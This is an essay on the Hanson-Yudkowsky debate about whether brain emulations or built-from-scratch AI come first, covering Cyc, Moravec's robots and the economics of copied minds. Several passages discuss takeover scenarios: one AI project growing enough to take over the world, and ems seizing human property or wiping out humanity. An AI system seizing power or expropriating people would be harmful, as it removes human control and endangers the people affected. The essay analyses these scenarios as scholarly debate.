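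Cars don't emulate the biochemistry of horses, he went on, and sonar doesn't emulate the biochemistry of bats. By the time engineers can reproduce a natural marvel, it is no longer a mystery, and they work backwards from the result they want. His argument was about which would come first, not when. Nobody in 1880 could have known whether powered flight would arrive before 1900, but a sensible person might have guessed that a machine unlike a bird would fly before a working copy of a bird's muscles and tendons did.

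Replying the next day, Hanson (2007) conceded that he knew of no important biological cases and that this "should give us pause". But he said that people often copy non-biological systems this way when the system is complex and they mainly care about how its outputs depend on its inputs. They record music and films, port software, and copy devices whose design they don't fully understand, and organisations copy one another's procedures. He asked whether anyone had ever really wanted to reproduce the input-output behaviour of complex biological software.

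Hanson was right that horses and bats are a poor guide. An engineer can design a car from a one-sentence description of what it is for, but nobody can describe what a brain does in nearly enough detail to design one. But his own examples are also imperfect comparisons. A recording reproduces a singer without any theory of singing, but it can't respond to new inputs. Ported software can, but somebody wrote the language it uses and documented the rules. An em would have to respond to anything, and its makers would have to discover the rules. The lack of precedents is therefore a reason to doubt that emulation will be easy, but only weak evidence that AI will come sooner.

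### Two to four centuries

Hanson's claim that emulation may come first depends on estimates of when AI and emulation will each arrive. In 2008, he based his AI estimate mostly on his own experience of the field. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, he guessed that the best chance of achieving advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind.

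Hanson began gathering other people's estimates in 2012, after the debate was over. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked researchers with about twenty years in a branch of AI how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He wanted them to judge the field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since anyone can look back and pick out the areas that did well. His own estimate, for work on probability, was 5 to 10 percent, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10 percent for knowledge representation.

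If twenty years of work covers 10 percent of the distance, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years. At 5 percent, it takes 400. Hanson's figure of "2 to 4 centuries" in his talk comes from this calculation. He thought emulation would plausibly take about one century, so on these figures it would come first by a wide margin.

The answers he collected up to 2017 were more varied than this summary suggests. Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20 percent. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1 percent, and Aaron Dollar gave the same figure for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability before the twenty years began. Hanson said in the talk that researchers typically saw no noticeable acceleration, which was true of the early replies. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a summary by a group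 that studies AI forecasts, mentions only one person who saw any. But four people on Hanson's full list reported some, including Henry Kautz, who had noticed it in language over the previous five years.

A larger survey using the same method gave a much shorter estimate. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the replies Hanson collected imply 372 years to human-level AI, while the replies to a 2016 survey of AI experts imply 36. Among the 2016 respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield, the figure was 142 years. Two-thirds of all the 2016 respondents thought progress was speeding up.

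Hanson's conclusion about order depends on which of these numbers you use. If AI needs 372 years, or even 142, a technology that takes a century arrives first. If AI needs 36, it arrives long before emulation. The method is weak whichever group answers, because nobody can reliably judge how far away a goal is when no one has reached it. It also assumes that the conditions of the past twenty years will continue. On the roadmap's middle estimate, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or nearly four-thousandfold in twenty years. Two centuries at that rate would multiply it by more than 10³⁵, which nobody expects. The method therefore can't support precise forecasts over centuries, and AI has since advanced much faster than most of Hanson's respondents' figures implied.

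Hanson's figure for emulation is also uncertain. He said in the talk that the wait depends on how detailed the brain models must be, but that even the worst case looked like roughly a century. The roadmap's hardware dates support that estimate if the models need no more detail than protein complexes. If they had to follow single molecules, the slower trend would delay the hardware until 2201. In the talk, Hanson presented emulation as plausible enough to consider, but not as obviously going to happen.

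### The scenario of November 2008

In his post *Emulations Go Foom* (22 November 2008), Hanson described how the first ems might reach the market. An em would be of little direct use if its running cost, adjusted for speed, were higher than any human wage (an em that works ten times as fast as a person can cost ten times as much). But exclusive rights to an em that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

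Hanson thought a project with a one percent chance of success might be worthwhile for society even at a cost of a trillion dollars, but that nobody could persuade investors to fund it. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. A one percent chance of a trillion-dollar prize is worth ten billion dollars on average, which is ten times the cost of a billion-dollar attempt.

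Most of these projects would fail within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for longer, and the others would learn from their failures what not to try. Eventually one team would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. This is weak support for the one-year estimate. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* had just listed several levels of detail that might work, and a rival that had chosen the wrong one could need much longer than a year to switch.

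The winning team would then make its em cheaper by trial and error. Hanson expected a few key insights to help, but most of the savings to come from many small improvements. When Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut the cost by several orders of magnitude this way, Hanson replied that he was measuring from the first em, which would probably include far more detail than it needed. By the roadmap's figures, simulating the firing of neurons instead of concentrations of molecules would cut the computing load by seven orders of magnitude, from 10²⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.

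Sales would begin when an em cost much less than the wage in some profession with people available to scan. Buyers and regulators might take months or years to get used to the product, and the team that made the first em might not be the first to sell one or to make one cheaply. After that, Hanson expected ems and their owners to dominate a much faster-growing economy. Shulman thought that a leading project could use its own ems to pull far ahead before any of this happened.

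Commercial pressure in this scenario favours ems that behave like people. A team knows it has succeeded when the em talks and works as a sane person would, and it repeats that test after each cost-saving change. The test is good at catching obvious madness but much worse at catching a slow change in what the em cares about, which might not show up in a day's work.

Hanson told his commenters that the scenario assumes emulation "without other forms of machine intelligence", so it gives no reason to think that ems would come first. It also leaves out what AI researchers would be doing during the decade in which most em projects fail. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from brain emulation to be useful in AI, and they named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation. A failed em project could produce a good model of how a piece of cortex learns, and an AI team could build on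 that model without copying a person.

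## Hanson's second argument: inherited content matters more than architecture

Hanson's second reason for expecting human-like machines applies even if nobody copies a brain. Suppose that a mind's capability comes mostly from a huge stock of knowledge, skills and habits, and that only people have such a stock. A team that builds an AI from scratch would still have to get most of that stock from people, so its machine would be human-derived.

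Hanson made this argument across posts and comments in the first ten days of December 2008. Hanson (2008), in *I Heart Cyc*, started with the career of one AI researcher. Six days later, *Wrapping Up* defined a system's *content* as its "small modular features" and its *architecture* as its "most important, least modular features". A feature is modular if you can add, drop or swap it without disturbing much else. The tax lawyer's knowledge of a filing deadline is content, and so is her habit of checking the date on a document before she reads it. The way her memory, attention and reasoning work together is architecture, because changing it would affect almost everything she does.

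By this definition, any one piece of architecture matters more than any one piece of content, so Hanson's claim must be about their total contributions. He thought the pieces of content might be so numerous that together they accounted for most of what a mind can do. Nobody has measured either total for a human brain, so both men had to argue from examples.

### What Lenat learned from Eurisko

In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But it never began improving itself rapidly, which he blamed on a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

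As Hanson tells it, Lenat decided that architecture was overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. A mechanic who has worked on fifty engines learns the fifty-first quickly because most of it reminds her of something she has seen before, while a program that starts with no knowledge can't make such connections. Lenat therefore began Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, in a notation based on logic. They meant to continue until they had enough to build systems that could ask questions, read and learn for themselves. Lenat also thought AI researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch, when they should have joined forces on larger shared collections.

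Hanson later added a 1993 passage by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha. They called content the bottleneck in achieving AI. They said that twiddling with "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation) gets you only so far, and that sooner or later someone has to "bite the Content bullet". They changed Cyc's code only when it couldn't handle some piece of knowledge.

Hanson found all this plausible. He argued that anyone who thinks Lenat's Eurisko was the best AI ever built should seriously consider the lesson Lenat thinks he learned from it. This is a fair point to an admirer of Eurisko, but it is weak evidence about minds. Eurisko had very little knowledge and, if Yudkowsky was right, very little insight, and either could explain its failure. The person who built a program also isn't always the best judge of why it failed.

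Hanson listed complaints people had made about Cyc, including its language-like format, its focus on answering questions instead of acting, and its secrecy. He also said it seemed to hold so small a fraction of common sense that it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. But if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source came close in size, scope and integration.

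Language models take most of their knowledge from ordinary text that people wrote for one another. Lenat overlooked this source when he forecast that a machine would need a great deal of hand-entered knowledge before it could learn by reading.

### Random symbols and a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's post and proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names inside it with random symbols and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc's statement that Paris is the capital of France would become something like "G117 bears G42 to G908", and very little in the system would then connect G117 to a city.

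He allowed that Cyc might really understand the word "four", since it could perhaps count, and that it might check some simple sets of axioms for consistency. He called the rest fake knowledge. Cyc also had no probabilistic reasoning, no decision theory, and no way to sense or act. He said he would fear Cyc no more than a large dictionary program, even if a million programmers worked on Cyc with a computer the size of a moon.

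Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random symbol, you could no longer converse, so this would be a terrible way to test the knowledge that lets you converse. He granted that conversation is a limited ability and that other ways of acting greatly expand what a system can know.

Hanson's test scrambles the words that pass between a speaker and everybody else, while Yudkowsky's scrambles only the labels inside the machine. A woman who lost all her words after a stroke could still find her kitchen and make tea, because not all her knowledge of kitchens is stored in words. Cyc had no such knowledge outside its symbols. A large enough web of relations might narrow down what the symbols could stand for, but by Hanson's own account Cyc's web covered little of common sense. Yudkowsky has the better argument about Cyc,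 but it establishes only that sentences in a database are the wrong sort of content. Hanson could accept this and still hold that a mind needs an enormous amount of the right sort.

Yudkowsky then compared Cyc to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share 95 percent of our DNA and much of the large-scale layout of our brains. You can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in that order, but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Since a chimpanzee's cognitive architecture is far more sophisticated than Cyc's, he thought it absurd to think Cyc understood this.

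Hanson answered that computers already do many things nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, and that AI researchers shouldn't limit themselves to chimpanzee behaviours. He argued that they should develop whatever weak ability is most likely to lead to stronger ones. He thought nobody knew whether answering encyclopaedia questions was the best place to start.

This was a sensible research policy, but it didn't address the chimpanzee example. That example shows that content is useless to a mind that can't take it in, but not how much of human ability comes from the brain and how much from what other people have put into it. A fairly small change in brain design seems to have let our ancestors learn far more from one another than chimpanzees can. Yudkowsky could attribute human ability to that change, while Hanson could attribute it to everything people accumulated afterwards.

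### Trading content between machines

If content matters most, it also matters whether AIs can share it. Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone could buy a standard database of cognitive content and plug it into a new chess player or data-mining program. He thought AI builders usually found it easier to start from some example data and have the program redo all the learning. The architectures proposed at conferences on general AI varied so much that he could hardly imagine any two exchanging content directly. His example of two AIs with separate concepts of an apple illustrated the same barrier.

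In *Shared AI Wins* (6 December), Hanson replied that almost every technology looks like this at the start. Inventors try a wide variety of designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People then slowly learn what works, popular designs become standard, and competitors turn to small variations on them. Those who keep to odd standards tend to become marginal. He thought AI was still at the stage of incompatible visions, partly because researchers were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems. Commercial software developers, he argued, try much harder to match standards.

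Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He argued that you couldn't build a working cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy that way either, because each needs a lot of good content as well as good structure. He thought Cyc might or might not get AI developers to start sharing content. If ems came first, he suggested, developers might share the contents of ems' minds instead.

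The history of technology supports Hanson's view that designs converge, but it is weaker evidence on whether machines with similar designs could exchange what they have learned. Two word processors can open the same file because somebody specified the file format in advance, but nobody specifies the format in which a learning system stores its skills. People cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another either, so they use speech, writing and demonstration, which are slow but work between very different people. AIs could share what they learn in the same way, through texts, examples or finished programs that each interprets for itself. Much of that material would then probably be in forms that people had devised.

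### Twenty big insights or 1,400 small ones

In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. Their systems would improve mostly by accumulating content, at a rate that depended mostly on how much they already had. Architecture would have only a minor influence. The whole AI industry might grow very fast in such a world, but he found it hard to imagine one project quickly getting far ahead of the others.

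In the opposite case, Hanson describes a chain of twenty deep insights. Each insight doubles the system's effectiveness, which is just enough for the project to find the next one. Together they make the system about a million times as effective.

Suppose instead that each improvement adds only 1 percent. A millionfold gain then takes about 1,400 of them, since 1.01¹⁴⁰⁰ is a little over a million. If a hundred teams each find fourteen and share them all, everyone gets the millionfold gain. A team that keeps its own fourteen secret while using everyone else's leads by about 15 percent. A team that works alone from scratch is only 15 percent better than when it began, which leaves it far behind the others. With big insights, secrecy gives a much larger lead. A team that alone knows three of the twenty is eight times as effective as its rivals, and in Hanson's version it is also best placed to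 find the fourth.

Hanson wrote in *What Core Argument?* that for one project to take over the world, its AI would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or at least 66 doublings (he wrote sixty). He reasoned that humanity is about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, so a system able to take over the world must be roughly that much bigger too, and that the AI would presumably start out far less capable than a human.

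Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't his scenario. He pictured some number of years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and further improvement after that. Six orders of magnitude is about twenty doublings, so the chain of insights that Hanson had dismissed as much too short would reach the top of Yudkowsky's range. But the two figures may not be comparable, because Hanson was measuring something like economic output and Yudkowsky gave no unit.

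Neither man had evidence for his choice of numbers. Hanson asked whether there was any sign that many such insights had arisen close together through natural selection. His impression was that AI researchers spent too much energy on the architectures of systems that had far too little content, which academics had little incentive to supply.

This arithmetic is about who gets ahead. It affects how human the machines would be only through the source of the improvements, and people could make a thousand small gains in chip design or search methods without making a machine any more like a person. Hanson's case for human-derived AI also depends on the missing content being mostly what people already have in their heads.

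### What a baby starts with

Hanson made that claim in the comments on *Shared AI Wins*, after he and Yudkowsky had compared what a baby and an AI would each start with. He suspected that people took "information" to mean facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when he meant any content that helps a mind focus its attention well. He agreed that well-chosen priors were the most important kind. He was happy to build in Bayes' rule, as Yudkowsky wanted, if someone could do it cleanly. But he didn't think it would get an AI very far, because the builders would still have to find a way to inherit big chunks of "the vast human content heritage".

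A doctor and a bright child can reason equally well about the same rash. The doctor's advantage is that she knows to ask whether the patient has been abroad, because other doctors learned from hard experience that it matters. The child could use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change her beliefs after hearing the answer, but she wouldn't know from the rule to ask the question.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they drew the line between architecture and content in different places. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky counted knowing to look for causes as architecture. Hanson counted anything that directs attention well as content. A readiness to look for causes fits both descriptions, so both men could feel vindicated if an AI that had it succeeded. Hanson's test of modularity settles some cases. You can remove the doctor's question about travel without changing the rest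 of her mind, but removing her ability to learn causes would destroy most of what makes her a doctor.

Yudkowsky also argued that people overrate content because they can see it. You can recite what you know about gravity, but not how your brain stores a memory or recognises a chair. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the same day as Hanson's post on Cyc, he called underestimating these hidden processes the root of all failure in AI. He also classed science and mathematics as a special kind of content, knowledge about how to find things out, and said that inventing science is not the same as rewriting your neural circuits.

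This is a good reason to distrust the kind of content Cyc's staff could type in. It is a weaker reason to distrust the content Hanson has in mind, which is broader and includes many habits people have never noticed in themselves.

### Einstein among the wolves

A reader commenting on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* took the case for inherited content much further than Hanson did. The reader wrote that a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would have a sort of smart wolf mind in a human body, because genes supply only a potential and culture makes the mind. The reader's phrase for this was "Minds are memetic", a meme being a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation.

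The reader also appealed to functional equivalence, the idea that you can replace any circuit in a brain with any other process that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. From these two premises, the reader concluded that the first general AIs people could build would probably lie in a small region around existing human minds, a claim Hanson never stated so boldly in the debate. If the best route turned out to be a brain-like design, it would be silly not to think of such machines in human terms.

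Someone replied by reversing the experiment. A cloned wolf raised by Einsteins wouldn't become another Einstein, because learning a human language and culture takes a brain that evolved for it. They also disputed that the underlying hardware could be ignored in practice. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, for instance, but only exponentially more slowly.

Like Yudkowsky's chimpanzee, the wolf shows that the right upbringing isn't enough. The example of Einstein among the wolves suggests that the right brain isn't enough either, though nobody has run the experiment. The important question for AI is whether a mind designed like neither a human's nor a wolf's could absorb human culture, and what it would be like afterwards. Functional equivalence can't answer this. It implies that somebody could build a machine that works as a human mind does, but gives no reason to think that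 the first capable machine would work that way.

### From brains to ems to AIs

Hanson applied his view of content to a much longer history in *Two Visions Of Heritage* (9 December). He used *heritage* to mean all the innovations in the design of cells and bodies, in human minds, and in the habits and processes of hunting, farming and industry. He thought most of it was modular content that had accumulated steadily through competition, with occasional changes of architecture.

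The older layers of this heritage grow more slowly, so people switch to newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought the next switch might come within a century, when people moved from biological brains to manufactured hardware and became ems. Ems would depend far less on what they inherited from biology, hunting and farming, but would still depend heavily on what they inherited from human minds and industry. For example, the tax lawyer's em would no longer need a liver but would still need her knowledge of tax.

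AIs would come later, when someone moved the content of minds into new architectures. Their internal design would no longer be close to ours, but much of what they knew and did would still come from people. Hanson thought our descendants might get lucky and also inherit an architectural change or two from us. He described the inherited content as "implicitly containing both beliefs and values". This is the main reason to hope that some human values would be passed on with the skills, though Hanson expected values to keep changing.

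Hanson's account of the last step is very brief, and it fits poorly with his later *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010). That piece compares minds to cities and argues that nobody could redesign either all at once. The land in and around New York, not counting the buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, yet most of the city's organisation was settled in the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works. Hanson said that minds, too, are full of parts that depend intricately on one another. If so, it can't be easy to move content from one architecture to another, because the content depends on the parts around it.

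There are two ways to reconcile the claims. Engineers could change the architecture a little at a time and let the content adjust. Or the new mind could learn from the old ones by reading what they write and watching what they do, as children learn from adults whose brains they can't inspect. The second way doesn't need ems, but it preserves less of the content, because a learner can pick up how people behave without picking up why.

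Hanson contrasted this history with the vision he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which an AI reinvents everything and the rest of our heritage can vanish more thoroughly than in the Biblical flood. Yudkowsky protested that this misdescribed him, and Hanson offered to correct any errors he pointed out. Two days later Yudkowsky posted a list of his positions. He wrote that a well-designed mind needs less sensory data and fewer computing operations than a human to do more, but still gets some teaching from people.

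The AI on that list also inherits from people, though the mix of skills and values is different. Yudkowsky expected it to need relatively little of our accumulated skill, but he wanted its values to come from the whole human species through a deliberate and very exact procedure. In Hanson's account, our descendants inherit our skills because they are useful, along with whatever values are mixed in with them. If Yudkowsky's procedure worked, a machine built to his plan could be closer to us in its values than Hanson's, even if it were stranger in almost every other way.

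### Moravec's robots

Fourteen years before the debate, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec described another kind of inheritance in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). In the late 1960s, AI researchers had been surprised to find that programs that did pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks from a table. Moravec's explanation was that our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, but perhaps less than a hundred thousand on rational thought. He estimated that the parts of reasoning that AI had successfully imitated were only about a millionth of the problem.

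If that is right, Cyc's staff were typing in the wrong part of our heritage. Most of what a machine would have to inherit is skill that nobody can put into words. Moravec thought that imitating nervous systems directly would be very slow. He favoured giving robots new abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them, with an occasional look at biology for the answers. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, with computing power measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS):

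| Dates | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating its surroundings and imitating others |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Several features of this plan make the robots more like humans. They need roughly human size, shape and strength because they work in places built for people. Programmers build up libraries of small modules for tasks such as grasping a particular object, much as Hanson's developers accumulate content. A third-generation robot can watch a person do a job and write its own program for it.

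But the robots don't get their motives from us in the same way. In the second generation, programmers write separate modules that reward or punish recent actions, and these modules determine what a robot likes. Moravec saw this as an advantage, since builders could make a robot that enjoyed serving people. He expected the fourth generation to have the general competence of human beings and to resemble us in some ways, but in others to be "like nothing the world has seen before". Those robots would design their own successors, which would be stranger still.

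He thought that in the very long run such beings might divide their minds into a detailed design, which they changed often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which they rarely changed. The constitution would hold their basic rules of conduct, because not even a superintelligence could foresee the effects of altering them. In Hanson's account, by contrast, the inherited values are mixed into the content, which never stops changing.

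### Three routes to human-level AI

In 2008 Hanson had presented ems and later AIs as successive steps in one history, but by 2015 he was treating them as alternatives. *AI As Software Broad Analysis* is a George Mason University proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, dated 17 May 2015. In it he distinguished three types of AI that might be the first to reach human level. Engineers might emulate human brains, they might accumulate software tools at a fairly steady rate, or someone might make a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds.

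Hanson had just drafted a long book about the first possibility, and he offered to spend three years on the second. He would assume that no single organisation dominated the field, and that AI software would have costs and benefits like those of existing software. In the first year he would collect the best available models of the cost of writing, testing and adapting programs. He would then apply them to systems near human level, and spend the third year refining and publishing the results. A budget for the project, covering May 2016 to May 2019, lists the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as sponsor and totals $264,525.

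According to the proposal, a partial emulation is worth very little, so ems would arrive abruptly if they came. Software that falls short of human ability is worth a great deal, which should make the transition smoother and easier to forecast. George Mason University's text does not cover whether the resulting machines would resemble people, and the case for resemblance is weaker for software than for ems. People would have written most of the tools, so the AI would be close to us in origin, but its design and motives need not be like ours. A payroll program, for example, contains much of what accountants know, but it works nothing like an accountant's mind and has no wishes.

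## The economics of a society of copied human minds

An em of an accountant would want money, get bored, make friends and worry about losing her job. Economists and psychologists have long studied people like her, so anyone who expects the first advanced AIs to be ems can start forecasting with existing tools.

Hanson has been using those tools on ems since 1994. In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists foresee some technologies in detail but predict their social effects from amateur intuition, which makes it hard for them to tell which technologies will matter most. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) explained that he instead applied standard social science to ems, without trying to be original. To keep the problem manageable, he treated each em as a "big opaque black box" that you either use or don't, and assumed that nobody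 could merge two ems or take out the part that does music. Yudkowsky had complained in 2008 that Hanson's models were full of opaque agents, and Hanson now made that opacity an explicit assumption. The assumption is reasonable as long as people can copy brains without understanding them.

### A contract lawyer who copies herself

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start out without her job, spouse or possessions. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which requires only that it earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn much more than that, the copy could even start out owing the price of its own brain and body and still be glad to exist.

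The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until wages fall to the lowest she will accept. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages down this far, as long as they couldn't conspire to keep wages up. There are then more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers lose their work.

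As an invented example, suppose an emulated lawyer costs $960,000 a year to run at human speed, this cost halves every two years, and human lawyers earn $60,000 a year. After *t* years, the annual running cost is 960,000 × 2^(−*t*/2) dollars.

| Year | Yearly running cost | Effect on lawyers' wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $960,000 | None, since humans are far cheaper |
| 8 | $60,000 | An em costs the same as a human |
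| 10 | $30,000 | Competition pushes wages towards $30,000 |
| 12 | $15,000 | Wages head towards $15,000 |
| 14 | $7,500 | Wages head towards $7,500 |

In year 10, a firm that charges the old $60,000 for a year of an em's work earns a $30,000 profit on each copy, so it makes more copies. Its competitor does the same and charges $50,000 to win clients. Adding copies stays profitable until the price of a year of legal work falls to about $30,000. If a human lawyer needs $20,000 a year to live, she can no longer support herself by practicing law soon after year 11, about three years after ems broke even. The em is no poorer in year 14 than in year 8, because her wage still buys a year of running time.

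Wages might take longer to fall in practice. Hanson noted in 1994 that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and that early uploads without ordinary bodies would threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors' jobs.

Hanson later described the wage floor more exactly to Gizmodo. The wage *w* for a type of job must fall to

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *p* is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete. If training the lawyer costs $1 million and there are 10,000 copies of her, each copy has to earn back only $100 of it. The last term matters because a uniquely good em with no rival could hold out for much more. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of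 four of hardware costs once a thousand scanned people were competing and engineers had found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. In year 14 of the example, that would allow wages of up to $30,000.

Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, is a harsh critic of the book but agrees with him on this basic mechanism. He wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but would finally work if people could copy minds like software.

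Human-like abilities would also make the change sudden. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared the tasks people do best to land, and the tasks machines do best to an ocean that rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. As machines take some jobs, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers. Ems would be good at roughly the same things as people, so once they were cheap enough for one job, they would be nearly cheap enough for most others and would take many jobs almost at once. An AI with a less human mix of abilities might take jobs over decades and raise wages in the remaining ones for much of that time.

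### Living without wages

People who can no longer earn a living could live on what they own. Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would lower ordinary people's wages but raise total wealth, so that someone with a typical share of all kinds of capital would be better off. He advised readers to invest in mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell fractions of their future wages. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate people who lost out instead of banning copying. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, which would make the eventual change more sudden.

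*The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) asked how people would keep consuming after their wages collapsed, and noted that Hanson's answer depends on them having a stake in the new economy. If investments double every month, $10,000 grows to about $41 million in a year, but someone with no investments still has nothing. In a passage of the book that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Hanson says that people without assets, charity or government support would probably starve.

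The em economy wouldn't need human customers. When a reader of Caplan's review asked what all these poor workers would produce, Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For ems, that means things like computers, energy and cooling.

Owning capital helps people only if ems respect their property. Hanson hoped that humans would be like today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings, partly because doing so would threaten laws that everyone else relies on. Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing what humans own, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year, which implies about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.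 After they debated in October 2016, he wrote in the comments on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent at most.

Caplan's calculation is correct, but his 0.5 percent figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that each generation's odds are independent of what came before, though ems who had depended on the same property laws for fifty generations might be less likely to abolish them. Even so, an upper limit of 30 percent is not very reassuring.

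### Are AIs Homo Economicus?

The wage argument would also hold if the lawyer were not human. Hanson made this point more generally in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection. *Homo economicus* is the simplified person of economic theory, who has consistent preferences and pursues them sensibly within a budget. Hanson argued that you can't tell from a simple economic model whether its agents are humans or AIs. A basic model of a labour market includes a wage, a number of workers and the amount of work each will do at that wage, but not the workers' histories or personalities. Some of its predictions should therefore hold even if AI turns out to be very alien.

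Yudkowsky replied that AIs might expand and redesign their own minds, which the agents in these models don't do. A human worker can spend her savings on a course but not on doubling the size of her brain. If an AI can use its earnings to improve its mind, and then use that better mind to earn still more, it may soon no longer face competition from many similar workers.

This is a good objection to only some of Hanson's conclusions. Human wages would fall whether a million small machines or one enormous machine did the work more cheaply. But the machines themselves would earn subsistence wages only if many of them competed on fairly equal terms. And a machine that had grown powerful enough not to need the law would have less reason to respect human property.

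In the 2012 talk, Hanson separated the predictions that hold for any human-level robot from those that need ems. Any robot that people can copy like software could travel over communication lines, drive down human wages, and live indefinitely if someone paid for its upkeep. Only ems would remember being human and still fall in love and gossip. Yudkowsky's objection is weaker in Hanson's early em era because nobody then can redesign a mind much. Hanson's economics is therefore more reliable for ems than for an AI built from scratch that understands its own code.

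### A thousand clans

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) applies research on humans to emulated minds, or ems, in almost every chapter. It assumes that ems arrive within perhaps a century, when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human. Compared with people today, their members would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The typical em would have a subjective age of fifty or more, because productivity peaks at roughly that age, and might work twelve hours a day.

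He also expects ems to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, since productive people today tend to be. These inferences are plausible only because ems resemble humans in design and behaviour, and some are still shaky. For example, if married people are more productive partly because they share the cooking and cleaning, marriage might add less to the productivity of an em whose home is virtual.

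The cost of running an em would be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Typical working ems would run about a thousand times as fast as humans. A physical body suited to that speed would be about a millimetre tall, and signal delays would limit natural conversation in virtual reality to ems within 15 kilometres of each other.

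Hanson used a firm of 341 people to show how running ems at different speeds could change management. Each boss has four subordinates, so the firm has five levels of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 people. One em running 21 times as fast could replace the 21 bosses in the top three levels at about the same hardware cost, and would not need the meetings those bosses held to learn each other's thinking. Slow speeds would make retirement cheap. In year 14 of the invented example, an em that retired to a thousandth of human speed would cost $7.50 a year to run.

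Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls *spurs*, would do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires when its task is done. Hanson thinks spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though what they learn on the job is lost. In one of his examples, a plumber makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of two-hour working days, but if he stays awake another fourteen hours, he and his copies have spent 2,000 of their 2,014 waking hours that day on plumbing.

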